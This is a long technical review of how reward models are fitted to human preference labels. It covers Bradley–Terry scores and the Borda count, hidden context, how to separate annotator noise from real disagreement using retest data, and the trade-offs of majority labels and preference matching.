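A Bradley–Terry model that predicts 70% for each of the first two comparisons has a gap of 0.85 in each. The gap between A and C is then 1.69, so the model predicts 84%, which is ten points too high. The model adds log-odds along a chain of comparisons, but pooling averages probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. When Mara's gap doubles from 2.2 to 4.4, her share rises by only nine points and the pooled share by half that. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, by Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of such models. The flattening of shares at large gaps also explains why, according to *The Sign Estimator*, the standard approach can give weak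 preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

When no set of scores fits the data, training settles on the closest Bradley–Terry distribution. A developer needs to know which response has the highest score in that distribution.

### The scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, answered this for cases with what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the instructions the annotator received, and random slips of judgment, so the result holds on both the taste reading and the error reading.

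A response's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the other responses on the list. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count if the developer has unlimited labels, samples every pair equally often, and lets each response take any score.

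The proof rests on the property that Bradley and Terry used to define their ratings, which is that each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If a response has score $t$ and the responses on the list have scores $r_z$, its predicted wins are proportional to

$$\sum_z \sigma(t - r_z),$$

where the sum includes a tie with itself. This sum rises with $t$, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked it out before Bradley and Terry did.

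Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A beats both B and C 60–40, and everyone prefers B to C. The Borda counts are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. With A's score set to zero, the fitted scores are 0.30 for B and −1.24 for C.

| Comparison | Share of labels | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
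| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but B wins only 40% of the time in the labels. Training a chatbot can enlarge this reversal. Aouad and colleagues tested idealized training on a chatbot that starts by giving the three responses equally often. With a score multiple of 1, the trained chatbot gives B 51% of the time and A 38%. With a multiple of 5, it gives B 82% of the time and A 18%.

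On the error reading, if errors are symmetric, A is the best response because it won both of its contests. The shares are consistent with annotators who all rank the responses A, B, C, misjudge A 40% of the time and never confuse B with C. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds this kind of reading built into the standard method, which assumes that when annotators disagree, "aggregation recovers the true signal". On this reading, the fit wrongly puts B first because it gives B credit for an easy win over C, as in Xing's example of uneven attention.

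Some developers take the majority vote on each pair before they fit the scores. In the example, the labels would then show A beating both B and C every time, and B beating C every time, so A would get the highest score. Halpern and colleagues identify this method as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Taking the majority vote first looks like data cleaning, but it changes which response the chatbot learns to give.

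### What the annotators stand to gain

On the taste reading, neither response is truly better. Whether B is better for the group depends on how much each side cares, which the labels don't record. The two sets of values below produce identical labels if everyone picks the response they value more.

| | Values of the 60% (A, B, C) | Values of the 40% (A, B, C) | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
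| **The majority barely prefers A** | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| **The majority strongly prefers A** | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of the average values from such comparisons, however many labels it has. They also show that the fitted scores get that order right when people's departures from the average value are independent and have the same distribution for every response, except for some unusual distributions. In the example, A divides people and B does not, so this condition fails.

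### The influence of the third response

If the developer had shown annotators only A and B, A would have scored higher. Adding C, which is nobody's favorite, puts B on top. Suppose each response is compared with rivals drawn at random and ties when it meets itself. Against A, response A gets 50% and B gets 40%. Against B, A gets 60% and B gets 50%. Against C, A gets 60% and B gets 100%. So A gains ten percentage points on B for each draw of A or B and loses forty for each draw of C, and it scores higher overall if C makes up less than one draw in five.

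Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to check how often this kind of dependence could matter. They treated the answers to each question as the options and applied Luce's formula to the answer shares to estimate how much groups of respondents valued each one. Changing how often each option was drawn could alter the Borda order in 306 questions and the top option in 136. Because the values were inferred and no respondent compared the options in pairs, these figures measure the Borda rule's sensitivity to realistic disagreement, not errors in an actual reward model.

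Chatbots make the problem worse because they produce the same answer in many wordings. If the chatbot in the example gave A in four wordings that annotators liked equally, C would be one response in six and A would overtake B. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies. It requires the developer to decide when two responses count as close.

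Real reward models also break the condition that each response can take any score, because one network scores every response. When scores are unrestricted, a response that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem showing that this can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The network may then fit the many comparisons that depend on one feature and misrank a pair on which everyone agrees.

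### A distribution for every response

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a way to detect hidden context, which they call distributional preference learning. The reward model gives each response a whole distribution of scores. In one version, the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and response $a$ beats $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right).$$

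This is Thurstone's Case III, with a neural network supplying the scale values and dispersions. A second, categorical version represents each response's score as a probability distribution over a fixed set of levels.

The normal version can fit the three-response example almost perfectly. A gets a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, while B and C get tiny standard deviations and means close to zero, with B's slightly higher. A's draw is then higher than both of the others 60% of the time and lower than both the rest of the time. A has the highest mean, but a cautious developer who ranked responses by a low percentile of their distributions would choose B.

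Siththaranjan and colleagues used comparisons published by Anthropic, in which some annotators judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was more harmless. They trained reward models on each set separately and on both together, without telling the models which instruction the annotators had followed. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions of the models rank responses by the 1st percentile of each response's score distribution.

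| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal version | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal version, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical version | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical version, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

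The method also detected the mixture. In the normal version, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but 53% when the two were combined. This was an easy case, because the annotators had followed two conflicting instructions. The test also compared ready-made answers and did not involve training a chatbot.

Shirali and colleagues later proved that no method that minimizes a loss over anonymous comparisons can reliably estimate how much people's reward gaps vary. The spreads fitted by the 2023 method therefore depend on its assumptions, including that the draws for different responses are independent. Its fit to the example implies that everyone sees B and C as nearly equal, but in one case in the table of values, the majority rates B at 0.9 and C at 0.

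### Why anonymous pairs hide the groups

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), gives a short proof that paired comparisons can hide differences in annotators' preferences. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and half the annotators have the opposite weights from the other half. For any pair, if one half chooses the first response with probability $p$, the other half chooses it with probability $1-p$, so the pooled probability is always 50%. Annotators who cared about none of the features would produce the same 50% split.

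Asking annotators to choose among three responses can distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half the annotators like long answers and half like short ones, with a utility gap of 2.2 for each step from short to medium to long, every pair splits 50–50. When all three are on offer, 45% choose the long answer, 45% the short one and 10% the medium one, whereas indifferent annotators would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three from each of a very large number of annotators determines the whole distribution of weights. Their result assumes that everyone follows a logit model, that the features vary enough, and that the responses people see are unrelated to their tastes. Without the logit assumption, even choices from every menu would not distinguish the two offices in Fishburn's example.

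The gain was modest in a simulation with two opposed personality types and a third type, where each simulated user gave one answer. Offering three options instead of two raised the accuracy of the chatbots trained for the opposed types from 52% and 55% to 58% for both. Chatbots trained with the users' types known reached 76% and 77%.

Knowing which labels came from the same person also helps distinguish disagreement from error. Each annotator in the worked example could judge both of A's contests. If there are two groups, 60% will choose A twice, 40% will reject it twice and nobody will choose it once. If everyone thinks A is best but misjudges it 40% of the time, independently in each contest, then 36% will choose it twice, 16% will reject it twice and 48% will choose it once. The pooled shares are 60–40 in both cases.

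*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) turns the same idea into a general measure by asking one annotator the same question twice. Two different annotators who compare A and B will disagree 48% of the time. If one annotator changes her own answer 20% of the time, stable differences between people account for the other 28 points. As with Birnbaum's true-and-error model, remembered answers and repeated mistakes would distort the result, here because the measure would count them as stable differences. Saravanan and colleagues add that some labels may come from people who had no preference and had to choose anyway. Repeated questions alone would not show how many people had no preference, but a "no preference" button would.

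### Whether the Borda count is a reasonable rule

There is a good case for choosing B, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors widely acceptable responses over those with a narrower majority. Comparisons do not reveal how much people care, so Borda and every other rule must choose a response without that information. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that when each annotator gives one comparison, any rule can choose a response with much less average value than the best one, and that its worst case gets worse as annotators respond more sharply to differences in value. The Borda winner's worst case is at least about twice as bad as the limit that applies to every rule, and it may be much worse.

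Critics answer that favoring widely acceptable responses can mean favoring bland ones. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium comes first in the Borda count, although its average reward is 1 and the other two average 1.33. A weak majority preference can also outweigh a serious need. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. A chatbot trained on these users' labels learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need the money.

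The rule also lets annotators benefit from lying. A would overtake B if more than a third of the annotators who rank the responses A, B, C falsely claimed to prefer C to B. Annotators would need to know how the developer combines their labels to try this, and probably few do.

One complaint about the Borda count is that nobody chose it. Developers adopted the Bradley–Terry loss to estimate a shared reward, and the Borda count came with it. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of how to combine people's interests "inherently a social and policy question". A committee could defensibly choose the Borda count, but it would fix the list of candidates before the vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the set of responses that annotators see as part of the ballot's design. When a chatbot generates that set, response B can beat response A simply because the chatbot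 wrote response C often enough.

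## Measuring annotators' noise and annotators' disagreement

Researchers commonly report how often annotators agree with one another. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the field and found that they seldom report how often each annotator gives the same answer when she sees a question again. Saravanan and colleagues' measure of stable disagreement needs both figures.

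### Two agreement rates for one pair

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) sets out the usual assumption about preference data, which is that each label is a random draw from the whole population. To see what this leaves out, suppose an annotator chooses response A over response B with probability $p$ every time she sees the pair, whatever she answered before. The probability $p$ may differ from person to person, and its average is $\bar p$. She gives the same answer twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Averaged over all annotators, the retest agreement is

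$$R = \mathrm{E}\big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big] = 1 - 2\bar p + 2\,\mathrm{E}[p^2].$$

Two different annotators, picked at random, each choose A with probability $\bar p$. They agree with probability

$$D = \bar p^2 + (1-\bar p)^2 = 1 - 2\bar p + 2\bar p^2.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$R - D = 2\big(\mathrm{E}[p^2] - \bar p^2\big) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

So the gap between the two agreement rates is twice the variance of the choice probability across people. The table applies this to a pair on which choices split 60–40.

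| | Retest agreement | Agreement between people | Variance of $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All noise:** everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 52% | 52% | 0 |
| **A mixture:** people change their own answer 20% of the time | 80% | 52% | 0.14 |
| **All disagreement:** 60% always choose A and 40% never do | 100% | 52% | 0.24 |

Agreement between people is 52% in every row because it depends only on the pooled share. We therefore can't infer from the agreement rate between annotators how much of their disagreement is noise.

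Remembered answers and repeated mistakes would still count as stable disagreement, and so would differences in what annotators take "helpful" to mean.

### A retest after three days

Direct evidence on preferences between chatbot responses is scarce. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history, one of which the chatbot had written with access to facts about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

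| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 15% |
| "slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 29% |
| all | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 20% |

The last column applies the true-and-error formula, which assumes that preferences stayed the same for three days and that mistakes were independent. It also assumes only two answers, but these annotators could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer counts as a change here. The formula therefore overstates how often people reversed themselves.

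The sample is very small. If strong and slight preferences were equally stable, a gap as large as the one in the table would appear about one time in six. If we treat the 46 strong preferences as independent, their error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 28%. The true uncertainty is larger because only ten people gave the answers.

On the taste reading, the same figures mean that an annotator who calls a response "much better" prefers it on 85% of occasions, and one who calls it "slightly better" prefers it on 71%. These probabilities correspond to logit gaps of 1.7 and 0.9. If larger samples confirmed the figures, they would give a rough ratio between the strengths of the two labels, which Khorasani and colleagues needed to set their margins and had to assume.

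A reward model could predict people's answers more accurately than their earlier answers do. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people it had not trained on, almost the same as the 73.9% of their own that people reproduced in the retest. But when we predict one noisy answer from another, either can be wrong. On the error reading, a model that knew each person's true preference would predict 85% of her answers.

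We cannot put these numbers into the variance formula, because each person judged answers to her own queries and nobody else judged the same pair. Borrowing an agreement rate between people from another dataset would mislead. In Anthropic's published comparisons, researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time, and Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that 50 new participants agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. Subtracting 63% from 68% would suggest almost no stable disagreement, but the two figures come from different people judging different kinds of pairs.

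As expected, people who repeat other kinds of judgments agree with themselves more than with others, but far from perfectly. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people's ratings of photographs correlated at 0.79 with their own repeated ratings and at about 0.67 with other people's. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two chatbot responses were, and later rated them again in the opposite order. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point on a five-point scale.

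### Answers with no preference behind them

An annotator may give an answer without having a preference to report. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people's answers at different times were only weakly related. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes in two datasets: PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses out of 100, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators score how harmful prompts are.

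An annotator's scores for two similar items were counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

Many of these pairs are not retests of the same item. Of the 136 pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses, so in more than half of them the annotator may have thought one response was better. No annotator in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues matched prompts by meaning, which gave them seven pairs. In four of the seven, they judged that one prompt was more harmful and should score higher. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" answers come from annotators who scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

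The better evidence comes from the three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. In those pairs, 17% of the answers differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Ghafouri and colleagues then took the 44 cases in PRISM where a person scored identical responses to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, and sorted them into four types.

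| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-attitude** | no preference | a polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| **Constructed preference** | a view put together on the spot | a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| **Measurement artifact** | confusion about the task | a reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
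| **Genuine preference** | a real but unsettled view | a reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The 25 non-attitudes do not give the rate of non-attitudes in PRISM, because the sorting left out everyone who scored a response consistently. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a reasonable preference about the content. They could not imagine one for greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes. Someone who gives a greeting 50 one day because it is ordinary, and 100 another day because nothing is wrong with it, may only be using the scale differently. Asking her to compare two responses would avoid that problem.

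Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the less consistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. For this result they use a different measure of inconsistency: the variance of an annotator's scores within a theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance they would expect if they grouped her scores at random. An annotator who gives every privacy prompt 80 gets a ratio of zero, while one who sees some privacy prompts as harmless and others as serious gets a higher ratio, even if she would repeat every score exactly.

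Annotators with high ratios also gave scores 13 points lower on average. Leaving them out removes a more lenient group, which would change majorities even if nobody's answers were noisy. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, the majority changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% therefore shows that the choice of annotators matters, but it doesn't measure how many answers are noise.

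### Whether random utility models can tell these types apart

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth training on. They object that random utility models do not distinguish her from someone with no preference, or from someone whose answers depend on the wording or order of the responses.

A plain tally of choices on a single pair of responses doesn't show whether an annotator is careless or indifferent. Suppose one annotator clicks at random without reading the responses, while another reads carefully and finds them equally good. Each chooses response A half the time, and the model gives both a utility gap of zero.

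More questions can separate the two annotators. If the developer corrects a factual error in A, the careful reader will start to favor A, while the other will stay at 50%. A random utility model fitted to each annotator's choices across many pairs would show that nothing about the responses affects the second annotator's choices.

The model can also measure the effect of order if the developer varies and records it. Suppose an annotator chooses A 90% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The tally is 70%. Let $g$ be the utility gap and $b$ the pull of the first position. The two log-odds give

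$$g + b = 2.2, \qquad g - b = 0,$$

so both are 1.1. Without the pull of position, she would choose A 75% of the time. The same method works for the wording of a prompt.

It is harder to distinguish constructed preferences from genuine ones. Ghafouri and colleagues define constructed preferences by how they arise, but detect them by how much they change with wording. A model with a term for wording can measure that change. But if two annotators both choose A 75% of the time under every wording, choice data, even from repeated questions, can't show that one had a settled leaning and the other worked out her view afresh each time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe the mental process.

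Asking annotators for their reasons might help, but their explanations can mislead. Wu asked 50 participants to choose the better of two responses and then justify the choice. On four trials each, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants didn't notice in 91% of these trials. One praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate" although it contained errors. The first choice could still have been a real preference, since the page showed only one response and people had no reason to distrust it, but a fluent justification is poor evidence of one.

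### Separating error from variation in inference labels

Researchers in language processing have studied the problem for longer, using labels other than preferences. Barbara Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) coined the term "human label variation" for disagreement that arises because an item is ambiguous or subjective, or has several plausible answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to preference data in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). They traced most disagreements to underspecified prompts, differences in response style and similar causes, and argued against treating disagreement as simple noise. Classifying disagreements by cause doesn't show how stable they are, because the same annotator may read a vague prompt differently on different days.

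Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built the *VARIERR NLI* dataset to separate labeling errors from legitimate variation. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without being told who had written it. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it later rejected their own explanation for it.

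For example, one text said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and annotators had to decide whether this implied that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called it a contradiction but later rejected the explanation, so the label counts as an error even though two others accepted the explanation.

The annotators stood by 89% of their explanations, but 188 of the 500 items had at least one error. After Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the labels that annotators had given but later rejected, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So some of the disagreement was error by the annotators' own standards, but much of it remained. The method misses mistakes that annotators repeat when they judge their own explanations. It may also count a change of mind as an error, because the annotators read one another's explanations before judging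 their own.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) used these data to measure how much of the variation comes from each source. One of its models is a logit that predicts whether a judge accepts a given label, with an extra random quantity for each item, judge, labeler and combination of judge and labeler. Logit fixes the variance of its own random term at 3.29, so the variance from each source can be expressed as a share of the total.

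| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 1.16 | 21% |
| The item | 0.94 | 17% |
| The combination of labeler and judge | 0.23 | 4% |
| The labeler | 0.02 | under 1% |
| The logit model's random term | 3.29 | 58% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in these data reflects stable differences between people more than a shared difficulty with certain items. The table gives limited support for that. Items account for almost as much of the variation as judges do, and some judges may simply approve more labels than others. There are only four annotators, and in four of the 16 combinations they judge their own labels, perhaps more kindly. More than half of the variation is in the random term, which could reflect taste or error.

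Chew and colleagues' data could support either the view that some items are hard or the view that some annotators are unreliable, depending on what counts as an error. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus label, the log-odds of an error varied more across items (standard deviation 0.74) than across annotators (0.30). When they defined it as a label that the annotator later rejected, the standard deviations were 0.05 across items and 1.19 across annotators.

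Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found that a classifier could identify which of the four annotators had written a label and explanation 57% of the time, and 96% of the time when it was given an average of 50 by the same person. The annotators clearly have stable habits. But features such as the length of an explanation and its use of negation were enough to reach 50% accuracy, so the classifier identifies annotators partly by how they write rather than by what they think of the sentences.

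### What the datasets leave out

None of these datasets has everything needed to apply the variance formula to preferences.

| Data | Records who answered | Same person, same item again | Several people, same item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | no | unknown | unknown |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | yes | yes, 75 times | no |
| PRISM | yes | only by accident | rarely |
| PluriHarms | yes | no, only similar prompts | yes |
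| VariErr (inference labels) | yes | only as judgments of earlier labels | yes |

Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items that their tests need. Chew and colleagues also say that datasets with repeated judgments are rare.

Developers will not find the noise by checking how accurately a reward model predicts labels. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping about 16% of the labels for a small model, and 33% for a larger one, halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses, but a developer who watched only accuracy could miss this.

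Repeating labels is cheap by comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a set of 10,000 labels, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. If the true retest agreement were 74%, those 500 repeats would measure it to within about four percentage points. Estimates for individual annotators would be much less precise. An annotator with the same true rate could easily score anywhere from 55% to 93% on 20 repeats. To measure stable disagreement as well, the developer would have to show the same 500 pairs to other annotators, for another $250.

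## How each reading changes what developers train and claim

Developers rarely repeat labels, so they have to assume what a minority label represents. If 40% of the labels on a pair favor response B over response A, the annotators who gave those labels may have made mistakes or may want something different. Papers often adopt one of these readings without arguing for it, through the words they use to describe what a reward model captures.

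### What papers say a reward is

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They described the reward as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments", which fits either reading. But they also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the probability of choosing clip 1 is

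$$0.9\,\sigma(r_1 - r_2) + 0.05,$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the total rewards of the two clips. This never rises above 95%, however much better clip 1 is. Their reason was that people have a constant chance of making an error, which doesn't fall to zero as the gap grows. For that 10%, then, they held the error reading.

Assuming that contractors answer at random 10% of the time protects the scores from slips. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and might click the wrong clip when the predicted rewards of the two clips differ by 10. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, that label adds a loss of 10, and training would shrink the gap to reduce it. With the assumption, the loss is only 3. But if the contractor did prefer the clip they clicked, the assumption discounts a real preference.

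In later papers, the name for the reward doesn't always match the reading. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot on a reward model. The paper assumes that a "true reward model" generates people's preferences. It traces disagreement to differences in culture and experience, and it aims for chatbots that reproduce the proportions of that disagreement. Its true reward therefore summarizes a population's tastes, although the name suggests the error reading.

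Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) do hold the error reading in *ChARM*, an Alibaba project on chatbots that play fictional characters. They take the scores to measure "relative quality" and the labels to be prone to noise because judging such dialogue is subjective. But one of the two things they score is how attractive the character is, and people might simply differ on that.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) explicitly adopt the taste reading in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, assuming that hidden groups of annotators each have their own reward function. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) combine the readings in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They assume that each type of person has an intrinsic reward and that each person's choices vary around it by the Bradley–Terry formula. Lambert describes a reward model's output as the probability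 that a response is "of high quality", but lists as an open question for the field whether to treat disagreement as noise or as a signal.

### A 60–40 split, maximized and matched

Suppose 60% of labels favor A and 40% favor B. The fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. As before, idealized training makes the probability of each response $y$ proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the response's original probability and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for changing the chatbot's behavior. The table shows how often the trained chatbot answers A if it gave A and B equally often before training.

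| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | Answers A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| no penalty | 100% |

On the error reading, a weak penalty is the right choice because the chatbot then gives the better answer almost every time, even though only 60% of the labels were right. On the taste reading, the same training makes the chatbot almost always give an answer that only a modest majority preferred.

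A strength of 1 reproduces the split only if the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often. If it originally gave B 90% of the time, it ends up answering A only 14% of the time, and if it originally gave A 90% of the time, it ends up at 93%. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses from Llama-2-7B, an open language model, one was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, since each added word multiplies a response's probability by a number below one.

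Their remedy is to drop the comparison with the original chatbot and reward diversity instead. Training then maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \ln \pi(y)\big].$$

This is the average score plus the entropy, the same sum the representative agent maximizes in the market version of logit. The best policy therefore follows Luce's formula, and the chatbot answers 60–40 wherever it started. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching. In their tests, it reduced a measure of the mismatch between the chatbots and the reward model's predicted shares by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for a smaller model, compared with standard training. They compared the chatbots with the reward model, not with people, so the result depends on what the reward model had learned.

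The main objection to matching is that it reproduces mistakes. If everyone prefers A but annotators err 20% of the time, a chatbot trained to match their answers gives the worse answer one time in five. Errors also distort the target when people's tastes differ. In the earlier example, 76% of people truly preferred one option but errors lowered its share of answers to 70%, so matching would aim at 70%.

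The problem grows with the number of possible responses. Suppose one good answer beats each of 100 poor ones 90% of the time. Its weight in Luce's formula is 9 and each poor answer's is 1, so a matched chatbot gives the good answer 9 times in 109, or about 8% of the time. The blue bus example shows the same problem with Luce's formula. Xiao and colleagues found that their unrestricted method did not produce natural text, so they confined matching to responses the original chatbot was already reasonably likely to give, which excludes gibberish but not fluent, mediocre answers.

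Even on the taste reading, matching can satisfy fewer users than always giving the majority's answer. If 60% of users want A, 40% want B and the chatbot can't tell who is asking, always answering A satisfies 60% of them, while matching satisfies $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$, or 52%. Matching makes more sense when users need to know how opinion divides. For example, Xiao and colleagues describe a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and would want to know whether its customers split 90–10 or 20–80.

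### Majority labels and filtering

Several common steps in preparing data, such as taking a majority vote, make sense only if minority labels are mistakes. If A is better and five annotators each have a 60% chance of choosing it, their majority vote picks A 68% of the time, and the vote of 101 annotators picks it 98% of the time. But if the 40% who choose B prefer B, a larger panel only makes the majority label more likely to leave out their preference. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers use majority labels.

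Developers also discard information that would be useful on either reading. Lambert describes how annotators mark their preference between two responses on an eight-point scale, from strongly favoring one to strongly favoring the other, and developers reduce the marks to a binary choice before fitting the reward model.

On the error reading, the natural next step is to leave out inconsistent annotators, although in the PluriHarms data this also removed the more lenient ones. Fang and colleagues filter pairs of responses instead of people. They trained reward models on about 9,500 pairs labeled by experts, applied them to 20,000 unlabeled pairs, and added the pairs with high-confidence predictions to the training data. They rewrote the pairs with the lowest confidence, for example by making the rejected response duller. The finished model ranked preferences 13% better than a plain Bradley–Terry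 model. But if the experts differ in taste, the low-confidence pairs may be the ones users would disagree about, and this method replaces them with pairs that have an obvious winner.

The error reading is easiest to defend when the developer sets the standard. If a written guide tells annotators to prefer the summary without factual errors, choosing the other summary is a mistake, even if the annotator likes it more. Lambert asks whether professional annotators follow such instructions or their own values. If they follow the instructions, the reward model learns the developer's standard, and calling the result "human preferences" is misleading.

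### Learning more than one reward

Comparisons don't always reveal which response people value more on average, so a developer who takes disagreement seriously can't count on recovering the average of their rewards. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the error can be arbitrarily large even with two annotators and two responses. Suppose 60% of the labels favor A. Both annotators may have a reward gap of 0.41 in favor of A. Or one may have a gap of 10 in favor of A and nearly always choose it, while the other has a gap of 1.4 in favor of B and chooses A 20% of the time. The average gap is then 4.3 in favor of A, with the same 60–40 split.

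Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues therefore learn a set of reward functions. They start with a pool of random candidates and put the labels in a random order. They go through the labels one at a time, keeping only the candidates that agree with each label, until one is left. If no remaining candidate agrees with a label, they skip it. They repeat this with new orders and slightly alter the survivors, which gives a varied pool. When some labels favor A over B and others favor B over A, the surviving candidate favors whichever has a label early in the order. The method needs no record of who gave which label.

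The proof that each group's best policy belongs in such a set assumes the labels contain no noise. If everyone preferred A but 40% of the labels were mistakes, the method would still keep reward functions that favor B, as if some group preferred it.

Halpern and colleagues describe another approach, which fits a small set of weighted rewards whose combined votes reproduce the observed share for every pair. For a 60–40 split in favor of A, the rewards that favor A would have a total weight of 60%. But as with Fishburn's two offices, different sets can reproduce the same shares, so the rewards in a set need not correspond to real groups of people.

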